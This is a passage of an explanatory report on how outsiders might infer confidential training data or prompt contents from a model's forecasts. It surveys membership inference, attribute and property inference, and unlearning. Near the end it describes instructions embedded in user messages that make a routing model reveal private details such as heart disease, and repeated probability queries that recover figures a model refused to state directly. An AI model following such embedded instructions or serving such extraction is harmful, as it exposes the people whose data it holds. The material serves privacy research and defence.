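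Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, tried the variant on 18 markets about the US conflict with Iran. Sixteen had an event that could be dated with reasonable confidence, but only 11 of those markets had opened before the event. Two of the 11 had complete price records, and only one of these met the last requirement, that the price move enough for the score to make sense. That market asked whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30. It opened at 25% and stood at 33.5% just before the event. The answer was eventually yes, so the score was (0.335 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.11.

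A single market can't show that the score detects insiders, and this one is a poor example. Traders disagreed about whether a US mission into Iran on April 3 counted as forces entering, and the price fell almost to zero before the official ruling that it did. Taking the price an hour before the ruling, as an earlier method would, gives a score of −0.33 instead of 0.11. Using the opening day's average trade price of 46 cents as the starting price would also change the score, to −0.23.

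A larger test had similar problems. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, began with 12,708 markets but could score only 88. Only 12 of those scores remained stable when the time of the event was shifted slightly. Of 32 markets from documented insider cases, only one qualified for a score, a contract on US approval of Bitcoin funds, which scored 0.012. None of the Venezuelan markets qualified. Words such as "strike" and "custody" often make it unclear exactly when the event in a contract took place.

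Prices from the Maduro raid show how much the score depends on when the final price is read. If the starting price is 5.5% and the final reading is 12.5%, just before the explosions, the score is about 0.07. Nechepurenko suggests taking the final reading at the public announcement, timed at about 5 a.m. Eastern. By then the price had reached 95.5%, so the score would be about 0.95, nearly all of it from traders reacting to the explosions and to Trump. (A starting price of 5.5% also breaks Nechepurenko's rule that a market should open between 10% and 90%.) Anyone comparing an AI's forecasts with public knowledge would have to date that knowledge just as carefully.

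### From bettors to models

If the allegations are true, secret information probably moved a public probability in the Maduro case, and the basic worry about AI forecasts is that secrets could affect them in the same way. The case is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for a model, because the insider's knowledge barely changed a price that thousands of other people were also setting. A ministry's model would publish its own probability, without other people's estimates mixed in.

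A closer comparison is a forecasting platform where people post probabilities. Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record suddenly goes to 100% on an open question and gives no reason. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for being wrong at 100% is infinite, so a careful forecaster would normally stop at 98% or 99%. Other users could reasonably suspect that the forecaster has private information, although the forecaster may have read a local newspaper that the others missed.

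Bettors also have reasons to be discreet, because being noticed reduces their profits and puts them at risk of prison. JURIST's *US soldier pleads not guilty to using classified intel on Venezuela* reports that, according to Polymarket's chief executive, the company flagged the suspicious activity and turned it over to the government. A model doesn't profit from its forecasts or face prosecution, so these incentives wouldn't keep its numbers close to the public baseline. However, an agency can review a model's forecasts before anyone outside sees them, which it can't do with a soldier's private bets.

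The number of questions matters more. Van Dyke allegedly placed about 13 bets, each of which cost money, on outcomes that Polymarket had already listed. An adversary with access to a model could ask it thousands of questions about dates and places of their own choosing, at very little cost.

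## Do AI forecasts show what a model was trained on?

Economists already put questions to language models in bulk to find out whether they can predict share prices or company investment. The quickest test is to try a model on past dates, but the training text may already contain the outcomes, which can spoil the test. This problem, called look-ahead bias, also provides some of the best evidence on whether training text can change a forecast that quotes none of it.

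### Forecasting a day the model has read about

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Its shares rose as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B whether Kodak's shares went up or down on July 29. They gave it only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and allowed the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Since the question contained no news, the answer must have come from training.

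Gao and colleagues add a model's probabilities of answering "up" and "down" to get a measure called Lookahead Propensity. A value near 1 means the model is very likely to answer "up" or "down", and a value near 0 means it is very likely to answer "unknown". They use the measure to estimate how strongly the model has memorised an outcome, although the value can also be near 1 when the model's answer is wrong.

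A model might memorise an outcome and still make no use of it when forecasting from a headline. The paper therefore separates the two steps:

forecast = μ + γLε

μ is the best forecast from the headline alone, and ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted from it. L is the strength of the memory and γ is how much memories affect forecasts, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a headline justifies a forecast of a 1% rise and the shares rise 5%, so ε is 4 percentage points. If L is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, the model forecasts a 2.6% rise. It would forecast 1% if γ were 0, however well it had memorised the day.

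Nobody can observe γ directly, but if it is above zero, forecasts should be more accurate where memories are stronger. To test this, Gao and colleagues had the model rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares. Each step up in the rating went with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher where the propensity was 0, and 0.30 points higher where it was 1. In a second test, the model used transcripts of earnings calls to predict companies' capital spending two quarters later. Its predictions were again more accurate where its memory was stronger, but the effect was smaller. Few newspapers report a company's quarterly capital spending, and the model rarely gave a definite answer about it.

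The result is good evidence that γ is above zero, but the test doesn't measure its size. The pattern might also arise because headlines matter more on days that the press covered heavily, which tend to be the days a model has memorised. Gao and colleagues reply that the pattern disappears in 2024, after the model's training data ends. That check is weaker than it looks, because the propensity was below 0.0001 for every question about 2024 share prices, which left almost no variation to analyse. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, so the model can evidently get useful information from a headline without having memorised the outcome.

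An adversary could ask the ministry's model about the island in the same way, without supplying any documents. The economists could look up what had happened to Kodak's shares, but the adversary would have to judge whether a surprising answer came from secret reports, public reports or a mistake.

### Telling memory from a good guess

Models can do surprisingly well on questions whose answers they have never seen. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models the name of a quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen strong quarter higher than a randomly chosen weak one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

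Their controls came mainly from ChronoGPT, a family of small models, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. A version whose training ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on growth from 2012 to 2024. It could not have read about those years, so the authors attribute such scores to associations with dates and eras. A similar question about interest-rate decisions was an even weaker test of memory, because models that couldn't have known the answers scored 0.79 on it. The authors drew no conclusions from it.

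Seven ordinary open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83 on the growth question. Arunkumar and colleagues compared them with ChronoGPT, switching versions each year so that it never had access to the outcome. ChronoGPT scored 0.48, and six of the seven ordinary models beat it by more than chance would explain. These models had probably learned which years had strong growth, but the data were too sparse to show whether they remembered individual quarters. Most of them are also larger than ChronoGPT, which may account for some of the gap.

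Someone reading the ministry's forecasts faces the same problem but has no such controls, since only the ministry can train a comparison model.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether these memories improved forecasts. They had each model read central-bank documents, then used its readings in a statistical estimate of current economic growth, repeated for 150 months. With readings from models that could have known the outcomes, the typical error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with readings from the date-restricted ChronoGPT. The test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% or more, so it doesn't show whether the memories helped. An agency that compared a few dozen forecasts made with and without its confidential data might likewise find no difference in accuracy. The forecasts could still be unsafe, because a forecast can reveal a lot about the data even when the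 data barely improves its accuracy.

### Which documents did the model read?

Another approach is to test whether a model was trained on a particular document. A model should assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so a common membership score, Min-K%, averages the logarithms of the lowest word probabilities in the document. The attacker needs the document's text and the model's probability for each word.

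Arunkumar and colleagues tested the membership score on OLMo-2, an open model whose training text anyone can search. They searched that text for distinctive 14-word passages from Federal Reserve documents and found matches for 183 of 189 policy statements released up to 2022, but for only 69 of 183 sets of minutes. The score separated statements from minutes well, with an AUC of 0.83. Among documents of the same type and year, it could hardly separate those in the training text from the rest (0.54). Without the second comparison, a researcher could have concluded that the score detects training data, when it was mostly distinguishing types of document.

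*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with share prices. The first version, in March, reported that membership scores could filter out memorised forecasts and make a trading strategy much more profitable. The revised version withdraws the claim about profits and explains why the scores failed. It tested whether five kinds of score could identify which of seven models, with different training cutoffs, had a given date within their training period. The best raw scores had an AUC of 0.99, which is almost perfect. But some models assign higher probabilities to nearly all text than others do, so the scores mainly reflected which model produced them. Once Roy and colleagues put every model's scores on a common scale, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, no better than guessing.

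The tests used sentences about share prices, such as "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at". Nobody knows whether any of the models had read those sentences, only whether the date fell before the training cutoff. The result is therefore evidence against using these scores to detect memorised share prices, but weaker evidence against using them to detect a report used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning comes late in training and uses far fewer documents, so such a report may leave a clearer trace.

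### Comparing errors with and without a record

Attackers can avoid much of this confusion by training their own models, as they do in the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). Researchers have adapted LiRA to models that forecast series of numbers.

Suppose a hospital has a model that takes 100 readings of a patient's brain activity and forecasts the next 20. An attacker has all 120 readings for one patient and wants to know whether the hospital used them to train the model. The attacker trains several dozen models of the same kind on different selections of patients, so that about half are trained on this patient's readings. Each model then forecasts the patient's last 20 readings from the first 100, and the attacker records its error. The models trained on the patient's readings usually make smaller errors. The attacker fits one bell curve to the errors of those models and another to the errors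 of the rest. The attacker then has the hospital's model forecast the same 20 readings and checks which curve fits its error better.

For example, the errors might average 2 for models trained with the patient's data and 3 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the hospital's model has an error of 2.1, that is about five times as likely under the first curve as under the second. The attack requires only the model's forecasts, not its weights.

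In *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, a study from Chalmers University of Technology and AI Sweden, Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) tried LiRA on two kinds of neural network, the long-established LSTM and the newer, more accurate N-HiTS. They used two data sets, TUH-EEG, which contains recordings of brain activity from a hospital in the United States, and ELD, which contains the electricity use of Portuguese households. Each model was trained on data from 20 people or households, and the attacker had to tell those 20 apart from 20 others.

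| Data and model | Single records detected, with 0.1% false alarms | People or households detected, with no false alarms | The same, if the attacker can't train on the target's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity, N-HiTS | 7.4% | 100% | 22% |
| Brain activity, LSTM | 3.6% | 35% | 8% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 2.2% | 53% | 12% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 3.5% | 38% | 9% |

The attack missed most individual training records, but a positive result was strong evidence that a record had been used in training. When the N-HiTS model forecast brain activity, the attack flagged 7.4% of the training records and 0.1% of the others, so a training record was 74 times as likely to be flagged.

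Detection was much better for whole people because each person supplied 14,881 overlapping records, and the attack multiplied their scores together. If each of 100 independent records made membership only 1.05 times as likely, together they would make it about 130 times as likely. Overlapping records are not independent, so the real gain is smaller. Johansson and colleagues found strong results on brain activity with only a small share of a person's records. By the same logic, an informer who contributed to fifty of the ministry's reports may be much easier to detect than any one report.

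The figures in the table probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. Each figure uses the measure of error that worked best, and "no false alarms" means none among 20 people, with a threshold that a real attacker would have to set without knowing the answers. The last column is more realistic for an outsider, who could rarely train models on the target's own data. But even there, the attacker trained models on data from other people in the same data set.

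Attacks on single records generally became more successful as the forecast length increased from 5 steps to 80. For whole households, LiRA peaked at about 20 steps and then got worse, while an attack that used a neural network to spot members of the training set kept improving. Adding more households to the data made all of the attacks less successful. If the same pattern holds for language models, a ministry that fine-tunes a model on a few sources and publishes long series of forecasts would be more exposed.

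LiRA seems a poor fit for secret reports because the attacker must already have the record. But if the ministry intercepted a message from the neighbouring government, that government has the original. It could in principle use LiRA to check whether the message was in the training data, and so learn that someone was reading its communications. It would also need to query the model freely and train good imitations of it, which would be difficult without similar reports. (Working out the contents of a record that the attacker doesn't have requires other attacks.)

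### Secrets that no document states

If no document mentions an order, a model's forecast can reflect it only if training combines clues from many reports. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) uses the term "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that takes some reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't appear in the prompt or the answer.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can do this with facts scattered across their training data. They gave five real cities invented names, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction from each one to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single statement was enough to identify a city. When asked which city each name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. City 50337 was Paris, and the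 model could also answer questions about the country and its food.

Another of their experiments is closer to the ministry's problem because the hidden fact was a probability. They fine-tuned models on individual tosses of a biased coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so a model had to combine many examples. They could tell which coin a model had trained on from the probability it gave to the coin being the 80% one, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models' absolute accuracy was not high, and their answers were useful only when compared with those of models trained on the other coin.

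Treutlein and colleagues built their data sets specifically to teach these hidden facts, with about 5,000 statements for each city. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. That judgement was about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

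Later work has extended the finding. In an experiment described in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models fine-tuned to choose risky options then described themselves as risky. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models learn more from sources that the rest of their training data supports than from sources it contradicts. If that holds for intelligence reports, an informer with a good record would shift the forecasts more than an unreliable one.

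These inferences can also be wrong. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, which studied five language models, argues that the same mechanism produces both correct and false conclusions, because models link concepts that occur together even when neither causes the other. Suppose the reports often mention fuel purchases shortly before landings because the navy exercises every spring. A model might then treat any fuel purchase as a sign of an attack, and its forecast would lead readers to infer an order that nobody had given.

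### Deleting the secret

Removing every mention of the order before training may not keep it confidential. In the city experiment, the model worked out that City 50337 was Paris even though that fact appeared in none of its training examples.

Researchers who try to make trained models forget facts have the same difficulty. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model has forgotten a fact only if nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) give an example from the Harry Potter novels. A model may forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both.

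Their method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target, then selects facts to delete so that every chain is broken and as little other knowledge as possible is lost. In tests on two recent open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, deleting only the target often left it deducible. Deleting the selected supporting facts as well made the forgetting much more thorough.

Intelligence reports rarely form such neat chains, in which deleting one link breaks the inference. They are more often separate pieces of evidence that add up. Suppose three independent reports, on leave, fuel and landing-craft crews, each multiply the odds of a seizure by 2.5. Together they raise the forecast from the public baseline of 6% to 50%. Deleting the fuel report would lower it only to about 29%, still nearly five times the baseline. The ministry would have to delete all three to get back to 6%,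 and it would then have no reason to train on reports about the island.

Finding the relevant passages is difficult too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried to stop models from acquiring medical knowledge while keeping their knowledge of biology. It found that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, so filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. The ministry might have to discard a forty-page logistics report because of one line about leave. It also can only search for secrets it knows about, so if nobody there has realised that the reports together reveal an order, the ministry won't know which lines to delete.

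### How close is this to classified data?

The experiments used public share prices and growth figures, invented puzzles, brain activity and electricity use. None involved classified reports or forecasts of geopolitical events, and some of these differences would probably make leaks less likely in geopolitical forecasts trained on classified reports. Newspapers covered Kodak's rise for months, and each hidden city appeared in thousands of training statements, whereas evidence of an order to seize an island might appear in only a handful of reports. The forecasts in the LiRA tests were series of 20 values, which give an attacker much more information than a single probability.

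Other differences could make leaks more likely. A ministry would fine-tune its model on the reports so that they affected its forecasts, while the look-ahead studies tested for a side effect of general training. The ministry would also probably use a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, perhaps one that reasons at length before answering. No published experiment shows how many reports it would take to move such a model's forecast from 6% to 50%.

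## What can outsiders infer about hidden training data from a model's predictions?

Attribute inference, unlike LiRA, works when the attacker has only part of a record. Research on using it against machine-learning models began in 2014 with a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

### Working backwards from a dose

The right dose of the blood thinner warfarin can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference, so researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from genetic results, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether an attacker who knew a patient's dose could use such a model to infer the patient's genetic results.

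The researchers trained a standard dose model on 2,644 patients. Their attacker can query the model and knows the target patient's actual dose, some personal details, how common each genotype is, and how large the model's errors usually are. The attacker gets the model's predicted dose for each possible genotype and compares it with the actual dose. A genotype scores highly if it is common and its predicted dose is close to the actual one. If the attacker doesn't know another detail, such as the patient's other medicines, the attacker tries every possibility and adds up the scores for each genotype.

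Suppose a patient takes 24 mg of warfarin a week, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 mg. VKORC1 has three genotypes, and the invented figures below show how the attacker would rank them. The "fit" column gives the height of the bell curve at the patient's real dose, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Genotype | Share of patients | Predicted weekly dose | Fit | Probability after the attack |
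|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 30% | 42 mg | 0.04 | 2% |
| A/G | 36% | 32 mg | 0.52 | 36% |
| A/A | 34% | 22 mg | 0.96 | 62% |

The attacker multiplies each share by its fit, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. The best guess would have been A/G without the model, but A/A is clearly more likely with it. A reader who infers an order to seize the island from the ministry's 50% forecast does much the same calculation.

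In the real data, the attack identified the VKORC1 genotype of 58% of the training patients. Always guessing the most common genotype would have been right for 36%. A model built specifically to predict the gene did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. But the attack learned almost nothing about CYP2C9, where it was no more accurate than guessing the most common genotype. (The study also tried differential privacy, which protected patients' genes only at settings that raised the risk of death in simulated trials.)

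### Patients the model had never seen

Fredrikson and colleagues also ran the attack on 853 patients whose records they had kept out of training. The attack was only about 3 points less accurate on VKORC1 for these patients than for those in the training data. A small average gap remained when they divided the patients differently 100 times, so the difference probably wasn't luck.

About 19 points of the attack's 22-point advantage over guessing therefore applied equally to people whose data wasn't used to train the model. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, conclude that the warfarin study's assessment of the risk was wrong. They argue that a data set can't violate the privacy of someone who isn't in it and has no connection to anyone who is, so only the remaining 3 points count as a privacy risk.

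This standard is sensible for protecting patients. Dozens of published papers had already reported the link between VKORC1 and warfarin doses, so an attacker hardly needed the model to learn it. But an intelligence agency's model may have learned links that nobody has published, in which case the other 19 points matter too.

### Could an attacker guess as well without the model?

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested the objection directly. One attacker had a sample of records similar to the training data but no access to the model, and trained a small neural network on the sample to fill in missing values (imputation). Other attackers had the same sample and could also use the model, so if they did better, the improvement had to come from the model.

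One of the two data sets contained records of 925,128 patients at Texas hospitals. The model was trained on 50,000 of these records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone, and the attackers tried to infer whether a patient was Hispanic. Always answering "no" was right 72% of the time, and so was imputation. Three attacks that relied on the model's outputs were right only 58% to 64% of the time, so an attacker would have done better without the model. A fourth attack multiplied the imputed probability by the model's confidence and reached 74%, but most of that accuracy came from the imputation.

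Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attacker can infer rare secrets, because an attacker can score well by always guessing the most common answer. Jayaraman and Evans therefore also had each attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data. Random picks would be right 28% of the time. The table shows how many picks were right when attackers combined imputation with different kinds of access to the model.

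| Similar records the attacker had | Imputation alone | With the model's outputs | With the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

Attackers who saw only the model's outputs gained little, and nothing when they had plenty of similar records. Access to the model's internals helped much more. The attacker starts with patients whose ethnicity is known, finds the ten artificial neurons whose activity best tracks it, and uses those neurons to score everyone else. In census data, attackers looked for the 6% of people recorded as Asian. With 500 similar records, 82% of the people this method picked were recorded as Asian, compared with 25% for imputation, which guesses from similar records without using the model.

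Even these attacks seem to have exploited general patterns rather than memorized records of individuals. Jayaraman and Evans removed the patients most exposed to the attack, about 39 in each run, from the training data and retrained the model. On average, about 23 of the 39 were still just as exposed, although the new model was not trained on their records.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on synthetic data, accepts that attribute inference is largely imputation, which means estimating missing values from known ones. It argues that the same is true of attacks on published synthetic tables, and concludes that any better method of imputation is also a better attack.

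Someone reading the ministry's forecasts sees only the model's outputs, which is the weaker position in these tests. An ally who receives a copy of the model, or a spy who steals one, would also see its internals.

### When the attacker's data are poor

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz defend attacks that use only a model's outputs. (Kabir and Mehnaz had helped devise one of the attacks that did badly in the Texas test.) They argue that it is unfair to compare these attacks with imputation from records that closely match the training data, because a real attacker would rarely have such records. Jayaraman and Evans had partly anticipated this objection by testing small and unrepresentative samples, and they too found that attackers learned more from models when they knew less to begin with.

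Kabir and colleagues used the Adult data set, an older collection of US census records, in which 52% of people had the trait the attacker wanted to infer. When only 10% or 20% of people in the attacker's own sample had the trait, imputation did worse than attacks that used only the model, however large the sample was. Those attacks were right about 70% of the time.

The paper also shows that some groups can be at much higher risk than the average. A model that predicts income may rely on marital status more heavily in some occupations than in others. An attacker can find these occupations by querying the model twice about the same person, once as married and once as single. If the model's confidence changes a lot for people in one occupation, marital status and income are probably closely linked there, so a person's income is a good clue to their marital status. The attacker doesn't need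 similar records, but does need to know each person's income and other details.

By concentrating on the most exposed tenth of the Adult data, the attackers became much more accurate:

| Method | Everyone | Most exposed tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Model's outputs | 71% | 87% |
| Imputation from closely matching records | 74% | 78% |
| Imputation from poorly matching records | 65% | 69% |

The model's advantage over good imputation depends on how the attacker chooses targets. These figures come from an attack that chose them by combining several details, such as occupation, race and sex. When attackers used occupation alone, the model and good imputation both reached about 82%.

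In the Texas hospital data, the attack correctly inferred patients' sex for all of the most exposed 1% of records, compared with about 61% of all records. But Kabir and colleagues had selected these records so that sex and medical outcome were much more closely linked in some groups than in others. The perfect score therefore shows how well the attack works when a group with such a close link exists, but not how common such groups are.

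An attack that exposes a tiny share of a population can still expose many people. Francis and Wagner describe a long dispute over whether published tables from the 2010 US census gave away people's race and ethnicity. The Census Bureau first presented an attack as evidence that they did, but guessing the majority group in each block was more accurate. In a revised analysis in 2023, the Bureau looked at people outside their block's majority and could identify race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population, or roughly 900,000 people.

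### Which comparison suits an agency?

The two sides disagree less than their papers suggest. Jayaraman and Evans make a good case that the attacks they tested reveal little about particular people in the training data. Kabir and colleagues show that a poorly informed outsider can still use the same attacks to learn a lot about the population the data came from. Both results fit a model that has learned general patterns that anyone can discover by querying it.

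Medical researchers want everyone to know how a gene affects a dose, so a model does no harm merely by revealing that pattern. The ministry, however, may need to keep the pattern itself secret. If its reports show that fuel purchases at one port come before landings, the neighbouring government would change its habits once it found out. An attacker who had closely matching records to impute from would already have something like the ministry's files. The ministry should therefore ask how much its forecasts add to what an adversary already knows.

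The answer depends on the adversary. The neighbouring government has its own navy's personnel files, so it learns nothing new from a forecast that helps identify an officer's unit, but it doesn't know that the officer has been talking to the ministry. A grain trader knows neither fact and may care only about the fuel.

The ministry can still use the comparison that Francis and Wagner favour, between people inside and outside the data, for the narrower decision of whether leaving out the officer's debriefing would protect the officer. If an adversary could infer the officer's unit just as easily from a model trained without the debriefing, removing it would achieve nothing, as with the 23 patients in Texas.

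It is difficult to estimate what an adversary could have guessed without the published statistics, but a test can avoid the need to. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) replaces each person's sensitive detail with a random value before computing the statistics for publication. General knowledge can't help anyone guess a random value, so an attacker who beats chance must have learned something from the published statistics.

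The attack first looks for values that the statistics rule out. For example, if one table shows three people over 80 in a village and another shows three widowed people over 80, every villager over 80 must be widowed. When several values remain possible, the attack estimates which is most likely. In tests on US census data, it used fewer published figures than there were people in the data and found the sensitive detail for 14% of its targets, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

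Readers of a monthly forecast similarly get a short list of numbers and can't ask for more. But the ministry's forecasts would probably reveal less about individual records than exact counts do, because a forecast depends only loosely on any one report. The attack also requires a similar data set and the target's other details.

### Facts about the whole collection

Property inference is an attempt to learn secrets about the training data as a whole, such as the share of the ministry's reports that cover the island. A hospital may want to hide how many of its patients have HIV, even if nobody could identify any of them.

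Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested whether language models reveal such properties. Their benchmark, PropInfer, uses ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' medical questions with doctors' replies. They fine-tuned three open models on it in two ways, training them to write either only the doctor's reply to the patient's message or the whole conversation.

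The main test used training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female. The attacker had to estimate that percentage. Asking the model directly was no better than always guessing 50%.

In the simplest successful attack, the attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and has it produce 2,000 continuations. Another model labels each imaginary patient as male or female, and the share labeled female is the estimate for the training data. Huang and colleagues averaged the results over three openings.

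A more elaborate attack requires similar conversations and knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The attacker fine-tunes about 40 imitations of the model, called shadow models, on data in which between 20% and 80% of patients are female. The attacker generates many texts with each shadow model, counts how often particular words appear, and trains a separate program to predict the percentage of female patients from these counts. The attacker then counts the same words in the target model's texts and uses the program to estimate the percentage in its training data.

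The table gives the average error in percentage points across the three true percentages. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 13.3.

| Model and what it learned to write | Counting patients | Counting words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, replies only | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Llama-1, whole conversations | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pythia, replies only | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Pythia, whole conversations | 3.8 | 4.4 |
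| Llama-3, replies only | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3, whole conversations | 1.1 | 3.9 |

Both attacks worked well on models trained to write whole conversations. Counting the patients in 500 texts from Llama-3 was enough to bring the error below 2 points. But counting patients was worse than guessing when the model had been trained to write only replies. These models had little training in writing patients' messages, so the patients they generated mostly reflected earlier training. Before fine-tuning, about two-thirds of the patients generated by each of the three models were female.

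Word counts still gave a better estimate than guessing for the two Llama models trained only on replies, but barely better for Pythia. Some of the informative words were obvious, such as "ovaries" for Llama-1. Less obvious ones for Llama-3 included "squats" and "cigarette", which appeared more often when fewer patients were female. Someone removing signs of gender from the model's text would be unlikely to remove those words.

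Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50,000 conversations and estimated what share concerned particular medical problems. For Llama-3 trained on whole conversations, counting gave an average error of 0.6 percentage points for mental disorders, which made up 5.1% of the data, and 1.8 points for digestive disorders, which made up 12.7%. The error was much larger for childbirth, at 4.6 points on a true figure of 10.6%. The researchers suspect that safety training had made the models less likely to write about pregnancy.

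### What this could mean for intelligence reports

Suppose the ministry fine-tunes a model on complete reports and lets an ally use it to draft text. The ally could have the model write several hundred reports and count how many are about the island. If the errors were as small as those for whole conversations, the ally could easily tell whether 40% or 10% of the training reports were about the island. It could also see when the ministry's attention had shifted by repeating the count each time the ministry retrained the model. The ministry could reduce the risk by training the model to read a report and write only a forecast, though the word counts suggest that some risk would remain.

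A website that publishes only probabilities would prevent both attacks, because they require text. However, Huang and colleagues point to earlier attacks that inferred properties of training data from the probabilities of simpler models. An adversary who could query the forecasting model might ask hundreds of questions about different countries and look for where its answers differ most from the public baseline. Large differences could suggest where the ministry has the most reports, or where it has one very good informer, but PropInfer doesn't test this approach.

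Most outsiders would find it hard to train shadow models because they don't have similar reports to train on. A rival intelligence service might, but a grain trader wouldn't. The attacker would also want to know which model the ministry had started from. When Huang and colleagues used shadow models built from the wrong model against one trained only on replies, the error rose from about 7 percentage points to about 20 where the true share was 30% or 70%. Defences are also beginning to appear. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes further training that shifts a model's output towards a chosen ratio.

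### A model that answers in probabilities

In October 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues published *Hidden Risks of Jev*, a study of a model whose answers look much like forecasts. Jev, made by the company TypeSafe, takes input from an application and picks from a list of options, rates something on a scale, or gives the probability that the answer to a question is yes. It doesn't write text. TypeSafe trained it to give calibrated probabilities.

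Testing for membership requires knowing what was in the training data, so Wang and colleagues ran this test on NanoJev, a small open system of the same type. They trained it on 1,000 invented customer-service messages, then tried to distinguish those messages from new ones by how confident the model was in its answers. The attack worked best on the yes-or-no question of whether a customer wanted to cancel a subscription, with an AUC of 0.75 and 22.4% of the training messages detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. On the other two tasks, choosing a support team and rating how serious a problem was, it detected only 1.9% and 3.7%, less than the 5% expected from random guessing.

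This is weak evidence of a risk to forecasts. The yes-or-no question most resembles a forecast and also revealed the most about the training data, but each task had only 50 new messages, so a 5% false-alarm rate amounts to two or three messages. The new messages were also worded differently from the training messages, which may have made the two easier to tell apart.

A second test, on Jev itself, is more relevant to a secret the ministry's model has learned. Wang and colleagues asked Jev how likely a statement was to be true, then asked again with one detail changed. A large drop in probability suggests that the model has learned the original fact. This method correctly classified 97.5% of 200 statements, half of them true and half invented.

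Repeated questions can also uncover a number. In the paper's illustration, a model gives a 94% chance that more than 3.0 million people in a country have heart disease, and a 91% chance that the number is at most 3.2 million. The true figure is probably between the two. If each answer reliably halves the range, ten questions can find one value among a thousand. An adversary could question the ministry's model in the same way to estimate how many landing craft are in a port.

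Wang and colleagues recovered ten facts like this, including income levels and disease counts, which GPT-6 had refused to give when asked directly. All ten came from public sources, so the test exposed no confidential data. But it suggests that forbidding a model to state a sensitive figure won't protect that figure if users can still ask how likely it is to be above or below a given value.

The paper's most striking result concerns information in the prompt, not in the training data. In this test, an application gives Jev a customer's private details along with the customer's message, and Jev decides which team should handle the request. An attacker writes a message asking for the billing team if the customer has heart disease and technical support otherwise, then sends a second message with the teams swapped. If the choice of team also swaps, it reveals the answer. The attack worked every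 time on Jev, for gender, age group, ethnicity and heart disease. (Language models can also guess people's age, location or job from clues in their own writing, as Staab and colleagues have shown, but that too reveals what is in the prompt, not what was in the training data.)

The same trick could work on a forecasting system that retrieves secret reports and adds them to the prompt. A user could ask for the chance of rain tomorrow and tell the system to answer 90% if any report mentions an informer in the port and 10% otherwise. NanoJev followed such instructions poorly, and its answers about heart disease were right only 51% of the time. If NanoJev did poorly because it is less capable, a more capable forecasting model would be easier to exploit this way.

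## What does differential privacy protect, and what does it leave exposed?

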